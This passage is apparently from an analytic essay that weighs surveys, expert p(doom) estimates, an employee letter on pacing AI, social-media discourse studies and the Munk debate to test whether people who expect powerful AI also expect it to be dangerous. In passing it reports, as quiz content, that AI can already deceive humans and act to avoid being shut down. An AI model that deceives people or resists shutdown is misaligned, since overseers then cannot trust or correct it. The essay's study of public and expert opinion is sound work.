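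Other executives gave shorter statements. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto adds that Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. These statements show that all three think the danger is serious enough to slow down for, but they don't show how large they think it is.

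In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google.

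The statement doesn't estimate the risk or mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the dangers. For the same reason, a signature doesn't show that the signer has a high p(doom). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis. Barak also signed, three years after explaining where he disagrees with the doomers.

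The letter is better evidence about capability. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, commented that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The signatories chose to sign, so we can't use the letter to estimate what share of employees agree. But it does show that many of the people building the most advanced systems expect powerful AI and work on it despite worrying about it.

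In 2025, Tegmark instead divided people in AI safety into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race at all. The first group typically argues that someone will build it regardless, so it should be a responsible company or country. The second argues that nobody could control it.

People on both sides of Tegmark's line can give the same p(doom). Suppose two people think the risk is 20 percent if a careful company joins the race, 25 percent if it stays out and others carry on, and 5 percent if everyone stops. Staying out and campaigning for a halt is then safer than joining only if the campaign has more than a one in four chance of success. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent will favor joining, while someone who puts it at 50 percent will favor staying out.

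Amodei is mostly on the side of racing, since he rejects a pause and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he now wants legal limits on how fast AI is developed. The letter's signatories could be on either side, because they asked only for the ability to slow down.

### How much risk still counts as safe

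Yglesias suggested that hardly anyone expects AI to be both powerful and safe, apart from a few people who welcome humanity's replacement. Public estimates can't show how common that expectation is, because famous people who give numbers are not a random sample. But they do show how much the answer depends on what "safe" means. This table includes the estimates discussed above and others from Alexander's 2023 list and Axios.

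| Estimate of the risk | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| About 1 to 3% | Pope and Belrose, Aaronson, the philosopher William MacAskill |
| 10 to 25% | Shah, Christiano, Amodei, Musk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton |
| 33 to 50% | Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy |
| Over 90% | Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy |

How many of these 13 estimates count as "safe" depends on the threshold. None is below 1 percent, though Pope and Belrose's is at 1 percent. Three are below 10 percent, and eight are below 30 percent. The estimates cover different outcomes, from any catastrophe to the death of everyone, so a change of wording could move an estimate near a threshold across it.

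The share of the 2026 safety leaders who count as expecting safety also depends on the threshold. None of them gave less than 5 percent, so nobody would count at a threshold of 1 percent. At 10 percent, fewer than a quarter would. At 30 percent, more than half would, though few of them would say they think powerful AI is safe. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, most of whom do not work on safety, were much less worried. When told to suppose human-level AI, about 62 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of less than 10 percent.

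So Yglesias is close to right about prominent believers in powerful AI if "safe" means as safe as a bridge or an aeroplane. He is wrong if it means only that things will probably turn out well, since most of the people in the table expect humanity to survive. A large group thinks that powerful AI is coming and will probably go well, but that the chance of disaster is still far too high.

People also differ about how much risk is worth taking. Aaronson once wrote that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He favoured going ahead with AI, with extreme caution, at about the same level of risk. Gus, the forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, called 1 percent a high risk. The two might therefore disagree about whether AI is "safe enough" despite having similar estimates of the risk.

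The estimates are not very stable. Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios. The economics writer Noah Smith argued early in 2026 that superintelligence would probably coexist peacefully with humanity, but a couple of months later he wrote that AI would inevitably disempower humans. When readers asked why he had changed his mind, he explained in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that things had become scarier since 2023, and also that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a worse mood.

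## What the public believes about AI's power and its danger

The surveys so far covered people who study AI or make careful forecasts about it. Pollsters have also asked the public about AI's power and its danger, but they usually publish one total for each question and seldom show how individuals answered both. Separate totals can still rule out part of Yglesias's claim, because two groups that add up to more than the whole population must overlap.

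### How much the public expects of AI

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. They described high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human, a less demanding definition than AI Impacts used. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2028 and an 88 percent chance that they would by 2068.

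Later American polls also found that most people expect powerful AI. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults online in April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities and adjusted the results to match the population. They estimate that 67 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, and only 15 percent thought this was not at all likely.

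The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 about two levels of AI. "Expert-level" AI pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman" AI significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five.

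The questionnaire probably influenced those dates. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full account, includes the descriptions that respondents read. They named companies working on each kind of AI and stated that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman could take months or even weeks. Someone who had never thought about the subject therefore read that such AI might be imminent shortly before giving a date.

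Swedes were more doubtful. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of adults in 2024, and about a quarter responded (1,026 people). Only 28 percent thought AI would lead to computers or robots that do every type of job as well as humans, but 34 percent thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. At least one in six of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence therefore did not expect machines to match humans at every job, which seems like the easier milestone. They may have doubted that machines could do manual jobs such as plumbing. AI Impacts found a similar oddity among researchers, who expect machines to do every task decades before they can do every job.

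### What two totals can settle

In April 2023, 67 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI at least moderately likely, and 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. These figures add up to 139 percent, so at least 39 percent of adults were in both groups, which is more than half of each group.

So most of the unworried expected AI to outthink people, and most of those who expected this weren't worried. Both halves of Yglesias's claim are false if "moderately likely" counts as belief. If only "highly likely" counts, which 40 percent chose, the totals guarantee only that at least 12 percent of respondents both believed it and weren't worried, which is too few to tell whether either half is true.

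Worry in daily life is also a weak measure of how dangerous people think AI is, since they can think a disaster likely without dwelling on it. But Elsey and Moss found that only 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if all of these people expected superhuman AI, they would make up only a third of those who did. The question about intelligence had no deadline, so some of the others may have expected superhuman AI to take more than 50 years.

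Zhang and Dafoe's survey separates beliefs about danger from beliefs about capability better, because they asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could exist and then say how it would affect humanity. Thirty-four percent expected harm. At least three quarters of respondents had given such machines at least a 70 percent chance of existing by 2068, so at most 45 percent of that group expected harm. People who had given a lower chance made up at most 38 percent of those who did not expect harm.

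This also counts against both halves of the claim, but the people who did not expect harm include those who answered "neutral" or "I don't know". Only 26 percent of respondents expected good results, and nearly all of them could be doubters, given the totals.

In Sweden, by contrast, most people who thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never arrive also thought AI would never do every job as well as humans. About 66 percent of Swedes held the first belief and 72 percent held the second, so at least 57 percent of those who held the first must also have held the second. However, because 72 percent of all Swedes held the second belief, this majority would exist even if the two beliefs were unrelated. The superintelligence question also combines power with danger. A person who answers "no" may think superintelligence is impossible, or may expect people to keep it under control.

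### Whether belief and worry go together

In their main results, Zhang and Dafoe don't compare when people expect high-level machine intelligence with whether they expect it to cause harm. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of 0.69 between expecting a good outcome and supporting development, but both answers are about whether the technology is desirable.

Elsey and Moss used a regression to find which beliefs were associated with worry about AI, holding the others constant. Expecting AI to do more harm than good had the strongest association, followed by thinking extinction likely within 50 years. Belief in superhuman intelligence had a weaker association than either.

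Belief in AI's power may affect worry more than this result shows. Expecting superhuman AI could lead people to think extinction more likely, which could in turn make them worry. A regression that holds their view of extinction constant leaves out this indirect effect. The result does suggest that many people worry for reasons that have little to do with AI surpassing human intelligence. Elsey and Moss propose that job loss and other social harms are easier to imagine than extinction.

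Comparisons by age and gender give mixed evidence on whether people who expect more powerful AI also worry more about it. Older people were less likely than younger people to expect superhuman AI and less likely to expect extinction, which is consistent with such a link. However, women were more sceptical than men about superhuman AI and more supportive of a pause in AI research.

The 2025 survey seems to show a clear link. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or can't yet do and sorted them by score:

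| | High score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks superhuman AI will be developed | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Calls possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Wants it never developed, or only once proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Calls curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

People who knew more were more likely to expect superhuman AI and also more likely to cite its dangers, but this result only compares three groups. If expecting superhuman AI and citing its dangers were unrelated within each group, the differences between the groups would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 across the whole sample. Any substantial correlation would have to come from within the groups, and the published results don't include the relationship between the two answers within each group.

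The test also favours worried people. Part of the score comes from knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who has followed the alarming news scores higher. Low scorers also agreed less with everything, including the argument that AI could help cure diseases. Some of them may have cared little about the subject or answered carelessly, which would make belief and worry rise together even if neither affected the other.

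Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* draws on another American survey, in which respondents gave both their expected dates for AGI and their views on risk. Cross-tabulating answers like these would take little work.

### Knowledge and use

People who rate their own knowledge of AI highly hold different views from people who score well on a test. In the 2025 survey, 36 percent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17 percent of those who claimed a basic understanding. Those claiming advanced or expert knowledge were also unusually open to development without restrictions. Forty-six percent of them supported it, as did 52 percent of people who work in AI or machine learning and 39 percent of daily users.

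These self-described experts look a little like Yglesias's optimists, who are relaxed about AI because they doubt it will advance very far. But the prevention they expect could come from governments as well as technical limits, and 59 percent of them thought superhuman AI would be developed. They resemble the low scorers, 39 percent of whom also supported unrestricted development, so some of them may know less than they think.

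In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics about AI's effects, on a classification described below. Their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent were not significantly higher. Self-rated knowledge was associated with expecting AI to matter, but only weakly, if at all, with expecting it to turn out well.

Using AI doesn't reliably make people comfortable with it either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 57 percent of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older people. Yet 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 or more. The generation that uses AI most is relatively pessimistic about it, even though daily users in the 2025 survey were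 relatively relaxed. Both can be true if young people who avoid chatbots are especially worried, or if something else about being young in 2026, such as looking for a first job, outweighs any reassurance from using AI.

### The public and the experts

Zhang and Dafoe asked the public when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how good or bad its effects would be, questions that AI Impacts had put to machine-learning researchers in 2016. When they combined each group's answers by the same method, the public gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, while the researchers gave it the same chance by 2061. The public also expected a worse outcome, with an average rating of −0.17 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), compared with 0.08 for the researchers.

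So the group that expected powerful AI sooner was also more pessimistic, as we would expect from the second half of Yglesias's claim. But with only two groups, any difference between researchers and the public could explain this. For example, researchers know how often their programs fail, but they also chose to build them and probably think them worthwhile. Both averages were close to zero, and the definitions differed. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the difference in definitions explains the gap in dates, because respondents in an earlier pilot with another definition also gave early dates.

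In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were still more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the United States.

Some of the public's ideas about AI come from fiction. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a notable share of open-ended answers mentioned two films. Someone who pictures a film villain when a pollster says "AI" can have an opinion about AI's danger without ever having forecast how powerful it will become.

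### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new online sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason, and one comment could contain several reasons.

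| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Is it a doubt about AI's power? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | No |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Unclear |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Mostly about timing |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | No |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | Partly |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Unclear |

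If most optimists doubted AI's power, those doubts should dominate this list. About 17 people said AI was not capable of causing harm, though some of them meant that it has no feelings or consciousness, not that it will lack skill. Another 74 or so said AI was not a threat yet. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, so "it feels like we're not close to this". Others in this group thought AI might well become dangerous later.

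At most 27 percent doubted AI's power, counting both groups and two people who said AI has no body. The share would reach about half only if everyone who said AI would not cause extinction, or who blamed science fiction, also doubted its power without saying so. Some of them clearly had other reasons, such as one person who was more afraid of governments using AI against their own people.

About 30 people trusted humans to control AI, which is the reasoning behind the "powerful and safe" position, but few argued for it as Pope and Belrose do. Many thought AI can do only what somebody programs it to do, so they may never have imagined a system that acts independently.

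"Other problems" was the most common reason partly because the statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. Somebody who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still think it very dangerous. 43 percent of the younger half gave this reason, compared with 28 percent of the older half, and many of the comments named climate change.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may invent a reason when asked. Short comments also leave out some beliefs. Someone who writes that climate change is more urgent may think so because powerful AI seems a century away, and 7.9 percent of those who disagreed gave both reasons. The true share of people who doubt AI's power is therefore probably higher than the comments suggest. Even so, the comments provide little evidence that such doubt is the usual reason people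 are calm about AI.

### One general level of worry

Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies and publishes decision-making tools, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. These ranged from low-quality AI content and cheating at school to superintelligence and the suffering of AIs. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that people who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others. A single factor accounted for about 50 percent of the variation in the answers, and the average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48.

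The study treats these as two pieces of evidence for an overall level of concern, but they are nearly the same fact. If 16 answers all correlate with one another at 0.48, the largest factor accounts for

(1 + 15 × 0.48)/16 = 0.51

of the variation. Some of the correlation probably comes from how people use a rating scale. One person ticks "extremely concerned" easily while another saves it for emergencies, and that habit affects all 16 answers. It can't easily explain why AI suffering worried people much less than anything else on the list.

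Most of the 16 problems don't require powerful AI. Scammers can already clone a child's voice, and students already submit essays that a chatbot wrote. A person might dislike AI because of these problems, or because they distrust the companies behind it, and then rate superintelligence as worrying because it is more of what they dislike. Since their worry would come from this general dislike, changing their forecast of AI's abilities might not affect it much. Newport shows that someone can have this attitude and still firmly doubt superintelligence. Conversely, someone who expects superintelligence but likes AI in general may rate every concern low.

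General attitude leaves about half of the variation unexplained. That half is specific to particular concerns or is noise. Forecasts of capability might explain some of it, but Clearer Thinking didn't ask for them.

The Swedish survey found a similar pattern in people's expected dates. Those who expected better living standards sooner also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between the expected dates for mass unemployment and superintelligence was 0.51. People who thought AI would advance quickly apparently expected both good and bad outcomes sooner.

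Travis M. also found no significant link between overall concern and either political leaning (conservative or progressive) or self-rated knowledge of AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics in the study, including age, sex, education and income, together explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern. The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) likewise concluded from a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 that AI is not a polarised issue, though it found partisan differences in trust in scientists.

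Trust in the government is more partisan, and the less trusting party has switched from Republicans to Democrats. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats, according to the Pew Research Center. People in different parties can be equally worried about AI and still disagree about who should deal with it.

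### The middle moves with the question

Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted Swedes into three groups by their answers to five yes-or-no questions about AI's effects. Optimists (47 percent) nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and few expected mass unemployment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The ambivalent (42 percent) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but 65 percent of them also expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Sceptics (11 percent) were unlikely to expect any of the five effects.

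The study describes opinion as polarised, but this kind of analysis always produces groups, whether or not opinion is polarised. The ambivalent group shows that many people feel both hope and fear.

The optimists' views on AI's power are harder to judge. They expected more from AI than the sceptics did, but a new cancer drug doesn't require powerful AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues left the question about human-level AI out of this analysis, so the optimists could be the soft sceptics Yglesias describes, who like AI as a product but don't expect it to change everything.

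In other polls, the size of the middle depends heavily on the question. Elsey and Moss compare their own results with a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, and the Future of Life Institute cites polls by YouGov and Quinnipiac University from 2025. These are the percentages who expected AI to do good or harm on balance:

| Poll | Good | Harm | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 (high-level machine intelligence) | 26 | 34 | 40 |
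| Monmouth, January 2023 | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 48 | 31 | 21 |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 29 | 40 | 31 |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 38 | 44 | 18 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 16 | 40 | 44 |

The share who expected harm stayed between 31 and 44 percent, while the share who expected good ranged from 9 to 48 percent. The two most different results came only three months apart. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have brought hostile machines to mind, but the share expecting harm was only 10 points higher there than in Elsey and Moss's poll. The two polls differed more in how many people expected good and how many expected an even balance. Many people who say AI will do more good than harm seem to hold that view weakly and readily choose a middle option when there is one.

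Many people are neutral or unsure about AI's effects. In 2018, according to AI Impacts, 18 percent of respondents answered "don't know" when asked about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, and 21 percent were neutral. In Pew's poll, the 44 percent who took neither side were mostly people who expected AI to be equally positive and negative for society (31 percent) or weren't sure (13 percent). Reporting only the two sides of that poll would make the public look much more decided than it is.

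Adding a deadline changes people's answers about extinction in the same way. In an April 2023 YouGov poll with no time limit, 44 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause human extinction. In Elsey and Moss's poll that month, 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten. These figures could all reflect a single view, that the danger is real but remote.

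### Agreement without much worry

People readily endorse precautions against AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI never developed, or developed only once it is proven safe and controllable. Respondents had rated lists of benefits and risks just before answering. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the institute released this result alongside its own call for a ban on superintelligence.

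Poll respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a precaution, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch. A pause on some AI research is easier to oppose, but it also had majority support. In 2023, YouGov tried three wordings and found 58 to 61 percent in favour, including 60 percent for a version that briefly gave the opposing case. Elsey and Moss found 51 percent in favour, and think their somewhat more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. Only 25 percent were opposed, so the preference for caution doesn't depend on a single wording.

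Yet 72 percent of the same respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4 percent picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. People may worry little day to day partly because they are more concerned for society than for themselves. In Clearer Thinking's results, 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35 percent about its effects on their own lives, and hardly anyone was more worried for themselves than for society.

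P(doom) doesn't capture some intermediate views. For example, a person can think that powerful AI is coming, want the government to restrain it, expect it to do some good, and rarely think about it. Elsey and Moss suspect that some poll answers about AI are "pseudo-opinions" that people form only when asked. If so, counting believers and doubters overstates how many people hold either belief, and new events could change the totals quickly.

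### What has changed since 2021

Pew has asked Americans nearly every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. It was still 52 percent in June 2026, when another 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 may be noise. The big rise came in the period when ChatGPT appeared, and concern didn't rise further over the next three years, even as AI systems became much more capable.

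Fear that AI will cause human extinction may have fallen. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In March 2025, 37 percent were concerned about this.

Meanwhile, Americans came to expect AI to have larger effects on work. The share who thought it would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, while overall concern rose by a single point. The picture changes when the public is broken down by age:

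| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Concern grew more in age groups whose expectation of job losses grew more. The youngest adults changed most on both questions, while people aged 50 to 64 changed least on jobs and became less concerned. With four groups, the rankings on the two questions would match by chance one time in 24, and the figures for each group are less precise than those for the whole public. Job losses are a harm in themselves, and AI could cause many of them without matching humans at nearly all intellectual work. Young adults may have become more worried because they now think AI is more powerful, or because they think it will take the jobs they were about to apply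 for.

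## Whether public debate shows the same pattern as surveys

Yglesias based his guess about AI optimists on months of reading and conversation, so much of his evidence came from people who choose to argue about AI. Those people sound more divided than survey respondents. *Why They Disagree*, the study of Lex Fridman's podcast guests, used language models to extract 209 conclusions about extinction risk and classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and only 16 (8 percent) as neutral. By contrast, about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome between 5 and 25 percent.

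The comparison exaggerates the difference because the podcast study counts conclusions, not people. A guest who puts the risk at 15 percent and explains why that is alarming contributes a pessimistic conclusion, and some guests contributed conclusions on both sides. But the same method can pick up neutral views, since it classed 34 percent of conclusions about AI and human relationships as neutral, so talk about extinction does seem unusually polarized.

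The podcast also provides a small test of Yglesias's claim. Ten speakers each gave one optimistic argument based on the lack of a credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six other optimistic arguments were based on the view that AI lacks the drives that would make it hostile, because people design it and it does not evolve. Doubt about superintelligence is a prominent reason for optimism, but it supports only about one in nine of the optimistic conclusions. Some of the others may involve other doubts about AI's power.

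### About 740 accounts on X

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) maps the debate about AI on X. It was posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk. Brooks started with about 50 accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He then looked at whom they followed and ranked accounts by a method like the one search engines use for web pages, in which a follow from an important account counts for more. He used a language model to score up to 1,000 posts from each account for relevance to AI. He removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which excluded celebrities such as Musk.

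About 740 accounts remained at the top of the ranking, with some 400,000 posts since March 2023. A language model summarised each account's views, and Brooks grouped the accounts by their summaries. This produced five groups:

| Group | AI's power | AI's danger | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI or superintelligence within 5 to 10 years | Catastrophic risks that engineering and good institutions can manage | Powerful and dangerous, with an intermediate view of the danger |
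| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence is coming unless governments stop it | It kills everyone by default | Powerful and dangerous |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power, more data and better algorithms lead to AGI | Developers can solve safety problems as they go | Powerful and safe |
| Open Source Democratizers | No clear forecast | A few companies may control AI | Unclear |
| Paradigm Skeptics | AGI is not imminent | Bias, exploited workers and environmental damage | Limited and dangerous |

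The Maximizers expect AI to be powerful but not very dangerous, and the Skeptics expect it to be dangerous but not very powerful. Both groups contradict the starker picture, in which people see AI as either powerful and dangerous or neither. No group sees AI as limited and safe, although Yglesias thinks most optimists do. Brooks's method would have missed many people with that view, because someone who thinks AI is a fad and mentions it twice a year would get a low relevance score.

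The choice of accounts could also have produced some of the clusters. People often follow others who share their interests and opinions. If the original 50 accounts included several safety researchers and several open-source developers, the search would tend to find more of each and fewer people who belong to neither group.

As in the Swedish survey, the method would have produced groups even if opinion had no gaps. Suppose the 740 accounts had estimates of conditional risk spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The five tightest groups would contain 148 accounts each, with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. A description of the top group would be about people who put the risk near 90 percent, even though the group would include someone at 81 percent and exclude someone at 79.

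Summaries can make the groups look even more distinct. If an account has posted both hopeful and worried remarks for two years, a one-paragraph summary will probably keep the main opinion and omit the hesitation. The same thing seems to have happened when Brooks used AI to find the main disagreements in 19 essays about AI's future. All five disagreements were framed as pairs of opposites, such as "Fast camp vs Slow camp" and "Solvable vs Intractable". Christiano, who thinks alignment will probably succeed but might not, fits neither side of the second pair. Brooks's online dashboard is more informative because it places the essays along a spectrum.

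The post describes the five groups without giving their sizes, so it can't show which view is most common. Brooks also had a language model estimate each person's p(doom) and expected date for AGI. Plotting these two estimates against each other would be a better test than using the groups. But p(doom) partly depends on whether a person expects powerful AI at all, and a model's guess from someone's posts is a poor substitute for asking them.

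Dupuis compared two other social networks, Bluesky (whose users lean left) and Truth Social (whose users lean right). Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed worries about superintelligence, but they were still overwhelmingly negative about AI. Views on Truth Social were more varied, and some users took warnings from Yudkowsky and others seriously.

The exact figures are unreliable. In the text, 64 percent of the claims from Bluesky are "very negative", but a reader pointed out that the chart seemed to label them "somewhat negative". Dupuis replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but was much more confident that positive posts about AI were scarce on Bluesky.

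### Who speaks and who gets heard

People who find AI unimportant mostly stay out of the public debate, as the commenter with the two-by-two diagram noted. Someone who thinks AI will be a useful office tool, for example, has little reason to write a book about it. This self-selection has the same effect as Brooks's relevance filter, except that the filter is deliberate.

People with moderate views may also speak less often. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people hold moderate views and 200 are at each extreme. If those at the extremes post ten times as often as the rest, they write 87 percent of the posts. A reader who judged opinion by the number of posts would think that few people held moderate views, when 60 percent do.

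The media then choose which views to repeat. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts stories about AI into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, which roughly match the four positions used here. Normalcy, the "limited and safe" story, is the least extreme. Morris cites earlier research showing that traditional and social media amplify extreme and negative content, and suggests that Normalcy may therefore get less attention. This is plausible, but she did not measure how much coverage each of the four stories gets.

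The 2023 statement on extinction risk shows how news coverage can make a moderate view seem extreme. According to Morris, some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long period. Headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

Sorting texts can also put the same person in two categories. Morris uses Amodei's essay about AI's benefits as an example of Hype, and in her discussion of Doom she names him among the signatories of the extinction statement. Altman also appears in both discussions. Counting these texts would suggest two opposed camps, even though the same men contributed to both.

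*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly contrasts prominent figures with the larger pool of AI professionals, whose expectations about benefits, harms and extreme risks vary substantially. It also warns that financial interests distort the debate. An investor and a rival company's founder may both have reasons to sound more certain in public than they are, while people answering an anonymous survey are at least not speaking to an audience.

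### A debate with two sides

At the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, summarised the speakers' positions in a table, from which these rows come:

| | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
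|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
| Could AI escape human control and threaten humanity? | Yes | No, because people won't build unsafe AI | No, because AI will be less capable than humans for a long time |

The format put LeCun, who expected powerful AI to be safe, on the same side as Mitchell, who doubted AI's power and thought that talk of extinction distracts from its present harms. Testing Yglesias's claim requires knowing whether the "no" side doubted AI's power or trusted people to control it, and the vote alone could not show which.

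Even an attentive listener can easily mistake beliefs about AI capability for beliefs about AI danger. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied that this range was for the chance of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how large people think the risk is. LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. An audience member who thought the risk from AI was 3 percent would be far closer to LeCun than to Yudkowsky in percentage points, but could reasonably vote that AI poses an existential threat.

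Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The final vote was 64 to 36. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the totals show only the net change. They would have moved by the same amount if 10 percent had switched one way and 7 percent the other. The electronic voting also failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and perhaps not everyone did.

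Audiences at such events are poor samples of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk about existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk if developers went ahead unimpeded rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. Those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. The word "unimpeded" probably raised the Harvard figures, but people who attend a talk on the subject are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

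Debaters may have a tactical reason to make the sides look further apart. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the risk made LeCun look moderate, and that undecided listeners sided with LeCun as a result. He suggested that Bengio might have done better with a more extreme partner, such as Yudkowsky. If organisers and speakers followed this advice, a debate would feature more extreme views because its audience preferred moderate ones.

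### Labels and imagined opponents

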